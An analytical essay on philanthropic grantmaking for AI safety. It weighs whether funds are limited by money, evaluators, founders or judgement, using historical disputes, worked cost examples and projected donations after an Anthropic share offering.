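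Three years later, both funds were closing. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund's successor has a new team and a different scope, so the old evaluation can't support a recommendation for it. Of the eight possible evaluators Giving What We Can approached in 2026, only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready for an assessment. Giving What We Can planned to finish that assessment by December and carry out several more in early 2027, after the new fund had made enough grants to examine.

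A new fund has no track record, and by the time its early grants have produced results, its managers may have left. Donors could learn more by following individual grantmakers from one fund to the next, but few funders publish who recommended which grant.

### The OpenAI grant

More information doesn't always settle whether a grant was good. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

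Defenders of the grant can argue that OpenAI would have grown with or without it, and that a board seat gave someone worried about catastrophic risk a say in a leading laboratory. Critics argue that it gave money and a reputation for safety to an organisation that went on to intensify the race to build powerful AI. Later events support both views. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 Toner and other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The board's safety-minded members evidently had some power, but not enough to make the dismissal last.

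The main disagreement is about what OpenAI and its competitors would have done without the grant, which nobody can observe. If Open Philanthropy had written down in 2017 how likely it thought OpenAI was to stay under nonprofit control, or how likely its board member was to change an important safety decision, it could now see which parts of its reasoning were wrong, but it still wouldn't know whether the grant did more good than harm.

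### A follow-up procedure

A fund could learn more about its judgement by combining three checks. Suppose it makes 100 grants and refuses 900 applications, and 40 of the grantees later ask for renewal.

When the fund approves a grant, the investigator writes down the probability that the project will complete an early step, such as hiring two researchers, by a set date. The investigator also estimates the chance that, after two years, an outside judge will think the project worth funding again, and the chance of serious harm. A colleague approves the wording so that the investigator can't choose an outcome that is almost certain.

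The fund also follows up with 50 refused applicants. It asks whether they found other money, how long the refusal delayed them and what they have done since. Half could be applicants it narrowly refused, where mistakes are most likely, and the rest a random sample of the other refusals. For teams that gave up, new reviewers would still have to judge the original proposal.

Finally, someone other than the first investigator decides on each renewal, because the first investigator may like the grantee by then or may not want to admit a mistake. The fund should ask the first investigator for a sealed recommendation too, so it can compare the two opinions afterwards. The drawback is that the second investigator has to learn what the first already knows, and the grantee has to explain the project again.

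The hours in this table are rough assumptions.

| Check | Staff hours | What the fund could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for 100 grants | 300 | Overconfidence of more than about ten percentage points |
| Follow-up of 50 refused applicants | 150 | Wrong refusals, if they are common |
| Second opinions on 40 renewals | 400 | A strong bias towards renewing one's own grants |

At $100 an hour, the 850 hours would cost $85,000. For 100 grants averaging $35,000, as the Long-Term Future Fund's did, that is 2.4% of the budget. It would be less than 0.1% if the grants averaged $1 million, but 28% if they averaged $3,000, so a small-grant programme should check only a sample.

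The forecasts would reveal large errors quickly. If investigators give each of the 100 projects a 70% chance of completing its early step, and those forecasts are accurate, between 61 and 79 projects will almost always do so. A fund that saw only 55 successes would know that its staff were overconfident. With 20 grants in one research area, the range would be about 50% to 90%, too wide to help much.

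The follow-up of refusals gives a weaker result. If the fund drew all 50 at random and found no good projects among them, the true share could still be as high as 6%. The fund would then have missed about 54 good projects among its 900 refusals, more than half the number of grants it made. Sampling more near misses would find more mistakes, but the fund would have to weight the results to estimate a rate for the whole pool.

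Second opinions on renewals could expose strong favouritism. Suppose the two investigators disagree about ten of the 40 renewals, and only the first wants to renew in nine of those cases. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 2% of the time. An eight-to-two split would be much less convincing.

It is harder to test whether evaluators can rank good projects. If the 50 grants with the higher forecasts succeed 60% of the time on average, and the other 50 succeed 40% of the time, the fund would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If its evaluators put only 54% of pairs in the right order, as the NIH panels did, the fund would need about 1,600 grants to have an 80% chance of distinguishing their judgement from luck.

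A fund that hopes for a few outstanding successes also can't easily judge its evaluators by results. If one grant in 100 is likely to do most of the good, a given set of 100 has a 37% chance of including no such grant, even if the evaluators are excellent. Judging them by their success rate could also push them towards safe projects. It is fairer to check whether about 10% of the grants they gave a 10% chance succeeded.

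BlueDot had made more than 1,200 grants by November 2026, which is close to the number it would need for the ranking test, at least when the outcome measured is whether grantees finish their work. Funders that make a few dozen larger grants a year would have to pool their forecasts and agree beforehand on what counts as success.

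## Which resource is scarce: money, evaluators, founders or judgement

A fund that has found 50 strong proposals and can afford 30 needs money. If it could afford all 50 but its staff had time to investigate only 30, it would need evaluators. Many funds seem short of several resources at once, and have to work out which shortage limits them most.

The clearest sign that money is scarce is that evaluators have investigated and liked proposals but refused them because the budget ran out. This happened to the manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund in 2026. A growing queue of unopened proposals suggests a shortage of evaluators. If staff have time to spare and few proposals come close to meeting the fund's bar, the fund probably needs more founders, though a very high bar would produce the same sign. If well-informed evaluators study the same proposals and still can't agree on which are good,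 the fund is short of judgement, and extra money or staff will mostly produce more grants of unknown quality.

A fund with a backlog of unread applications may still be limited more by money than by evaluators. Suppose a fund receives 300 applications, reads 240 and finds 40 above its bar, but can pay for only 25. If the 60 unread applications are of similar quality, about ten of them are also above the bar. Hiring someone to read them would raise the number of strong proposals the fund can't afford from 15 to 25. The new evaluator would help only if some of those ten were better than the weakest of the 25 it already funds. Money for 15 more grants would let the fund support 15 strong projects immediately.

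### The 2019 dispute over vetting

In 2019 the effective altruism community seemed to have both money and people to spare. *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019) examined why new organisations still struggled to get funding. Its author, who stayed anonymous at first to avoid jeopardising projects that might need grants, estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations wanted to use the community's billions to hire its job-seekers. The author knew at least five founders in this position.

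The post offered two explanations. Grantmakers might have had high standards because they feared that weak organisations would damage the movement's reputation. Or they might have had too few staff, so they held off or funded an established organisation when they couldn't check a new one in time.

The evidence was mostly anecdotal. One start-up reached the interview stage before the funder said it had nobody with the expertise to evaluate such projects. Another approached at least four funders, three of which deferred to the fourth. That funder promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and had still not replied. These anecdotes show that some funders were overstretched, but not whether the start-ups were any good.

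Claire Zabel, who made grants at Open Philanthropy, replied that vetting was close to the problem but not quite it. Funders had already made many of the easy grants, and each remaining one took more work. Sometimes the evaluator didn't know the team or found the case confusing. Often the applicant had a vague idea and needed help to sharpen it, plan the project or find colleagues. Zabel wanted more experienced grantmakers who could also act as mentors. Zabel also suspected that lowering the standard for funding would be bad for the world, but couldn't easily explain why, so outsiders couldn't assess that part of the argument.

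Denise Melchin's EA Meta Fund had time to spare for vetting, but few people were starting projects in its area. Melchin therefore thought that the fund lacked mentoring and outreach, and planned to ask for proposals on particular topics. Melchin said other areas were different, so this account doesn't contradict the anecdotes about overstretched funders elsewhere.

Another commenter blamed a shortage of senior people with expertise and good judgement. A grantmaker assessing an ambitious AI alignment project would have to consult specialists, but junior specialists would hesitate to endorse it, and the few people with enough authority were busy with other work. Adding staff to a fund would then help less than it seemed, because they would be waiting for the same experts.

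Someone else objected that venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in the fields they invest in and, like many grantmakers, rely heavily on the strength of the founders. The objector also said that most projects in the community weren't technically difficult. That is a reasonable argument for funding a conference or a training course without asking an expert, but a weaker one for funding research that could do harm a non-expert might not notice. Venture capitalists also learn from sales and share prices whether they chose founders well, while grantmakers have no comparable feedback.

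The EA Angel Group tried to add evaluators by bringing together individual donors to assess projects, but it ran out of proposals. The donors referred fewer projects than the organisers had expected, and the organisers lost about five months trying to discuss sharing applications with the EA Grants programme. Some of the apparent shortage of vetting may therefore have been a failure to get proposals to people who had time to read them.

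### From surplus to shortage

By 2021 money was easier to find than projects. A post that later linked to *EA is vetting-constrained* was titled "How to turn money into AI safety?", and Zvi struggled to find worthy applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund used regrantors to address its shortage of evaluators.

FTX's collapse in November 2022 removed a major source of funding, but the people in the field remained. By 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had applications it would have funded under its old threshold. More evaluators would have done little to help those applicants, because the fund was short of money.

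This reversal took less than two years. Someone who trained as a grantmaker in 2021 because the community had more money than it could place would have entered a field that was short of money. A fund deciding whom to hire has to forecast which resource will be scarce when the new staff are working.

### The 2026 dispute over grantmakers

By May 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety, was again short of staff. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient often hired fewer people than it had planned, so when a strong candidate turned down an offer, it often ended up with one fewer grantmaker.

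The post was a recruitment notice, and its figures measure how much money a new grantmaker would handle. If the same $30 million would otherwise go to nearly equally good projects a year later, the grantmaker's contribution is mainly to get the money out a year earlier. That may be worth a lot to a funder who expects advanced AI soon, but it is worth much less than $30 million.

Scott Alexander, who has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, didn't see why the money would go unspent. He thought five groups that test AI systems, train researchers or support journalism about AI could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. That totals $50 million, more than the lower figure Muehlhauser gave for a grantmaker's first year.

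Alexander pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if it is too hard to do well, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group could still lack money even if Coefficient thought it was performing well. They point to different shortages.

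| Why a good group may still lack money | What is scarce |
|---|---|
| It wants a wider range of funders, and other funders have less to give | Money from outside Coefficient |
| It could do good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient's bar | Projects above the bar |
| It has recently found uses for more money, and Coefficient can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months | Evaluators |
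| It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or expansion | Evaluators |

Two of the four support the claim that evaluators are the bottleneck. Muehlhauser did not say how common each one was. He also suggested that Alexander's information might be out of date, since some groups might recently have won large grants. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not as generously as Alexander wanted.

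Alexander had called the extra grants "net positive", which is a lower standard than Coefficient's bar. But he had good reason to doubt that a lack of staff was holding up all the unspent money, because an evaluator who already knew METR or MATS could probably decide fairly quickly whether to grant another $10 million. Muehlhauser's better answer was that he expected new staff, at least on his own team, to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, whereas he believed that almost all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants came from applications. The fund can therefore make useful grants in a month while Coefficient still needs people for slower work.

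A reader suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. This would help the fund's evaluators distinguish groups that Coefficient had no time to review from those that fell below Coefficient's bar. Muehlhauser also had private information that made him doubt some of the fund's grantees, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices.

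Job applicants had a different complaint, with one commenter arguing that a funder can't be short of talent if it turns down even one qualified person for lack of "fit". When Alexander made a similar point, Muehlhauser replied that he had hired several people straight from university or graduate school, and that all of them had moved large sums of money within 18 months. But Coefficient can hire only so many such people before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them. The shortage of evaluators may therefore partly be a shortage of managers, which a larger pool of young applicants wouldn't fix.

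### Counting grantmakers

Another critic of the post compared the number of grantmakers with the number of people they might fund. Extrapolating from an earlier count, the critic estimated that 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety, or 28 for each of the roughly 50 full-time grantmakers in Hazell's estimate. If organisations average ten staff, each grantmaker would have fewer than three to look after. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants, so the workload would be even smaller.

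A Coefficient grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the number of people who could work in the field if funded was more relevant. Besides approving or rejecting proposals, grantmakers also help develop new projects. One worked with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing problems in information security, and Heron then started programmes to address them.

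The critic found this unconvincing because almost anyone could count as a potential worker. If there were one grantmaker for every worker, surely some grantmakers should switch to doing the work. Abundant money might be a reason for talented grantmakers to leave and run projects themselves.

Neither ratio shows how much one more grantmaker would add. One grantmaker for every 28 workers could be enough if most grants are simple renewals, but far too few if each new project needs months of help. But the critic was right that if a new grantmaker would otherwise have founded a good organisation, the field loses that organisation.

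### What an hour of evaluation is worth

A fund that is short of staff can compare grants by the value they add per evaluator hour. A grant's surplus here means the good it does per dollar beyond the funding bar, where one unit is the good a dollar does at the bar. The figures below are invented.

| Grant | Surplus per dollar | Evaluator hours | Total surplus | Surplus per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
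| $5M renewal | 0.2 | 20 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| $50,000 grant to a new applicant | 3 | 10 | 150,000 | 15,000 |
| Founding a $10M project | 2 | 300 | 20,000,000 | about 67,000 |

The small grant does the most good per dollar but the least per hour of staff time, so a fund with idle staff and little money should make such grants first. A fund with plenty of money but few staff should found projects and renew large grants, and may reasonably refuse the small one.

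The example also shows why funders have turned to active grantmaking. Founding a project takes 30 hours per $1 million granted, compared with four for the renewal, but it is still the better use of time because the new project does much more good per dollar. A $10 million project that did only as much good per dollar as the renewal would yield less than 7,000 units an hour, far too little to justify the search.

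The comparison assumes that the search for a founder succeeds. If every search takes 300 hours and only half of them produce a project, the value drops to about 33,000 units an hour. At least three searches in four must succeed for founding projects to match the renewal. If evaluators can recognise a hopeless search after 100 hours and stop, a 50% success rate is enough to match it.

Mistakes about value affect a renewal more than a new project. If the evaluator has overestimated the value of each grant by 0.1 units per dollar, the renewal's surplus halves to 25,000 an hour, while the new project's falls to about 63,000. The 20 hours spent on a renewal may not be enough to detect an error that small.

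Even if renewals took less time, there would still be a case for founding projects, because a fund has a limited number of grantees to renew. Suppose an evaluator has 1,600 hours a year and spends 400 of them on 20 of these faster renewals. The remaining 1,200 hours could go to four new projects with a total surplus of 80 million, or to 120 small grants with a total surplus of 18 million.

### Finding founders

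Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient was not receiving good applications for many of the gaps it wanted to fill, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies. Founders are scarce too, but grantmakers can find more of them by searching longer. He credited much of the success so far to people from outside Coefficient's immediate networks, without naming them. Coefficient had closed one of its open calls to free staff for the search, so some people with their own ideas lost a way to apply.

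Coefficient Giving is searching for founders on a larger scale through *Project Tailwind*, which describes top talent as the bottleneck to progress. In the same month, Coefficient named staff time as the main limit on its own work. Both can be true, since each search for a founder uses staff time. Tailwind also delegates part of that search to others through talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals.

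Project Tailwind mixes active and passive grantmaking. Coefficient Giving lists projects it wants to see, but founders can propose others. It says in the programme's FAQ that it does not expect to answer every submission and may stop accepting them if too many arrive. It also advises people to talk to those already working on a problem before starting anything new, because joining an existing group is sometimes better. That advice matters when experienced people are scarce, since two small groups may each need a director, a fundraiser and an operations manager.

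The first grants in the programme last 9 to 18 months, but a team that makes quick progress can apply for more money after three months. This should reduce the cost of backing the wrong founder. It doesn't show whether a project started because of Coefficient's search, since some founders would have started anyway. If half of the $10 million project's surplus would have appeared without Coefficient, founding it is worth only 33,000 units an hour.

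The $160 million grant to Resolution is a less certain example of active grantmaking. According to Resolution, its founders included Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, head of research at Timaeus. Coefficient did not have to discover these people, and the public accounts don't say that it proposed the organisation or recruited its leaders, so the grant looks more like a very large bet on a known team.

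That could still be an excellent use of evaluators' time. Resolution said the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Two evaluators working on nothing else would have spent 480 hours. If the grant had a surplus of only 0.2 per dollar, like the renewal in the example, their work would be worth about 67,000 units an hour, as much as founding the $10 million project. But if Coefficient overestimated the grant's value by 0.4 per dollar, the grant would lose 32 million units. Resolution gets $52 million of the total only if it meets conditions on hiring and its need for computing power, which limits this risk.

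Resolution also shows how a new organisation can draw on people who were already doing similar work. It began with researchers from Timaeus and from the AI Security Institute's alignment team, which had run a £30 million research programme. Coefficient should count what the researchers achieve together beyond what they would have done in their old jobs. Resolution argues that putting them in one large team with ample computing power will speed up the work considerably. If so, the gain could be large even though few of the first staff were new to the field.

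EA Funds, which is run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, agrees that organisations and founders are scarce but proposes a different remedy. Its Transformative AI Fund, launched in 2026, takes applications from anyone and usually makes grants of less than $150,000. EA Funds argues that the number of founders depends partly on how much people must risk to try, because most have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. A first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. EA Funds also expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it would never have known to ask for.

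Open applications and active searches find different projects. An active search can reach people who have never thought of founding anything and so wouldn't answer an open call, but a funder can only search for ideas it already has. The evaluator-hour example is therefore a reason to prefer active searches only for projects that the funder can already describe.

### Judgement and the end of the Long-Term Future Fund

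Caleb Parikh led the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017 and was replaced by the Transformative AI Fund. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), he explained why he was leaving. He thought the community's ability to notice and act on important considerations that others underrate was a bigger bottleneck to distributing billions of dollars well than "evaluator hours".

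Parikh doubted that full-time grantmaking develops this ability. Grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, so few of them know any area deeply enough to back an idea that others dismiss. Past commitments also make it hard for them to change direction. The Long-Term Future Fund had relied mainly on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded. That gave its managers first-hand knowledge but left them little time for applicants.

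At Coefficient's scale, better judgement could matter more than more evaluator hours. If a new evaluator moves $30 million a year at a surplus of 0.2 per dollar, that adds 6 million units of surplus. Raising the average surplus by 0.01 per dollar across $1 billion of grants would add 10 million. Coefficient knows how to hire evaluators, but nobody has shown how to improve judgement enough to produce even that 0.01 gain, and a fund would struggle to detect the improvement if it happened.

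Parikh thinks dedicated staff help with large numbers of small grants. EA Funds has given the new fund a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, partly because it believes a full-time leader was the main reason for the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund. These views are largely compatible if small grants are limited mainly by staff time, and decisions about where billions should go are limited mainly by judgement.

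Funds can also lack the legal support to make grants they already favour, in which case a good lawyer could help more than another evaluator. Parikh wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics, created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. He found himself limiting what he would consider to suit the Centre's operations.

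He and the other managers also had better uses for their time, and he thought a new team should not inherit a reputation built on particular people's judgement. The managers planned to direct about $2.8 million of the remaining money themselves, largely through Lightcone Commons, and to start the new fund with about $0.9 million. If a fund's record depends heavily on a few people, hiring more staff under the same name does not guarantee grants of the same quality.

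### Money from the AI companies

Funders are preparing for much larger sums. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company is also putting 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes nonprofits getting ready to expand.

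The reported totals are hard to interpret. Inquisitr cites an estimate that the fund, staff pledges and company matches could together provide $156 billion. At the offering valuation, 5% of the company is worth $75 billion, and the founders' pledge of $112 billion would bring the total to $187 billion. The $156 billion therefore can't include both in full, and it may leave out the founders' pledge altogether. None of these figures is an annual budget or covers AI safety alone.

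Share prices could quickly change how much money is available. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the shares opened more than 30% above the offering price but lost part of that gain the same day. Some investors already doubted that the company, which was still losing money, could keep growing so fast. Chen asked people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One relayed a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Someone also suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because money might be worth less if AI had stalled.

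If the founders give away the full $112 billion over ten years and half of it goes to existential risk, the field would receive $5.6 billion a year. If instead the shares fall by 80%, the giving takes 20 years and a tenth goes to existential risk, it would receive $112 million a year, a fiftieth as much. If each grantmaker handles $30 million a year, the field would need about 187 more grantmakers in the first case and four in the second. Both scenarios are possible, though neither is a forecast, and funders would need very different hiring plans for each.

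EA Funds, citing Nan Ransohoff, argues that the next 12 to 18 months will do much to determine whether the field can grow in time to use the money. But FTX's collapse showed the danger of planning around money that hasn't arrived. A funder can prepare with less risk by sharing applications, testing part-time evaluators and backing small pilots than by encouraging a grantee to triple its staff in the hope that unknown donors will pay their salaries in 2028.

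More money also wouldn't fix every funding shortage. Muehlhauser said that some groups want a wider range of funders, and donors who all made their fortunes from the same company would only partly satisfy them. A group that campaigns against Anthropic might not want to depend on Anthropic shareholders, or the shareholders might refuse to fund it.

### Why fast growth favours familiar grantees

When a fund gains money faster than it gains evaluators, it has good reason to give much of that money to groups it already knows, even if no evaluator is biased towards them. In the example, an hour spent evaluating a large renewal is worth more than three times as much as an hour spent evaluating a small new grant, even though the new grant does far more good per dollar. Redwood Research and Epoch AI were existing grantees when Coefficient approved their multi-year grants in 2026, and Resolution's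 founders already had strong reputations.

Giving known groups more money can be sensible if they have good uses for it. But a group's tenth million may do much less good than its first, and a fund that is short of time may not notice. Evaluators also learn little about new applicants this way, so the same groups will again be the easiest to fund next year. Newcomers outside the main research centres and professional networks will find it even harder to get funding, because they take more work to vet.

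The example also leaves out what small grants can lead to. Suppose one in 50 of the $50,000 grants eventually leads to a $10 million project that would not otherwise have existed. If that project has a surplus of 2 per dollar and takes 20 hours to vet, the average value of a small grant rises from 15,000 to about 53,000 units an hour, slightly more than the renewal. A fund that looks only at this year's surplus would miss most of that value.

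Other funders can take on the small grants. Manifund reports that BlueDot took over Coefficient's career-transition funding in September 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund was set up for early-stage projects. But the new fund's seed money of about $1 million would pay for only 20 grants of $50,000. If one in 50 such grants leads to a major project, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 will.
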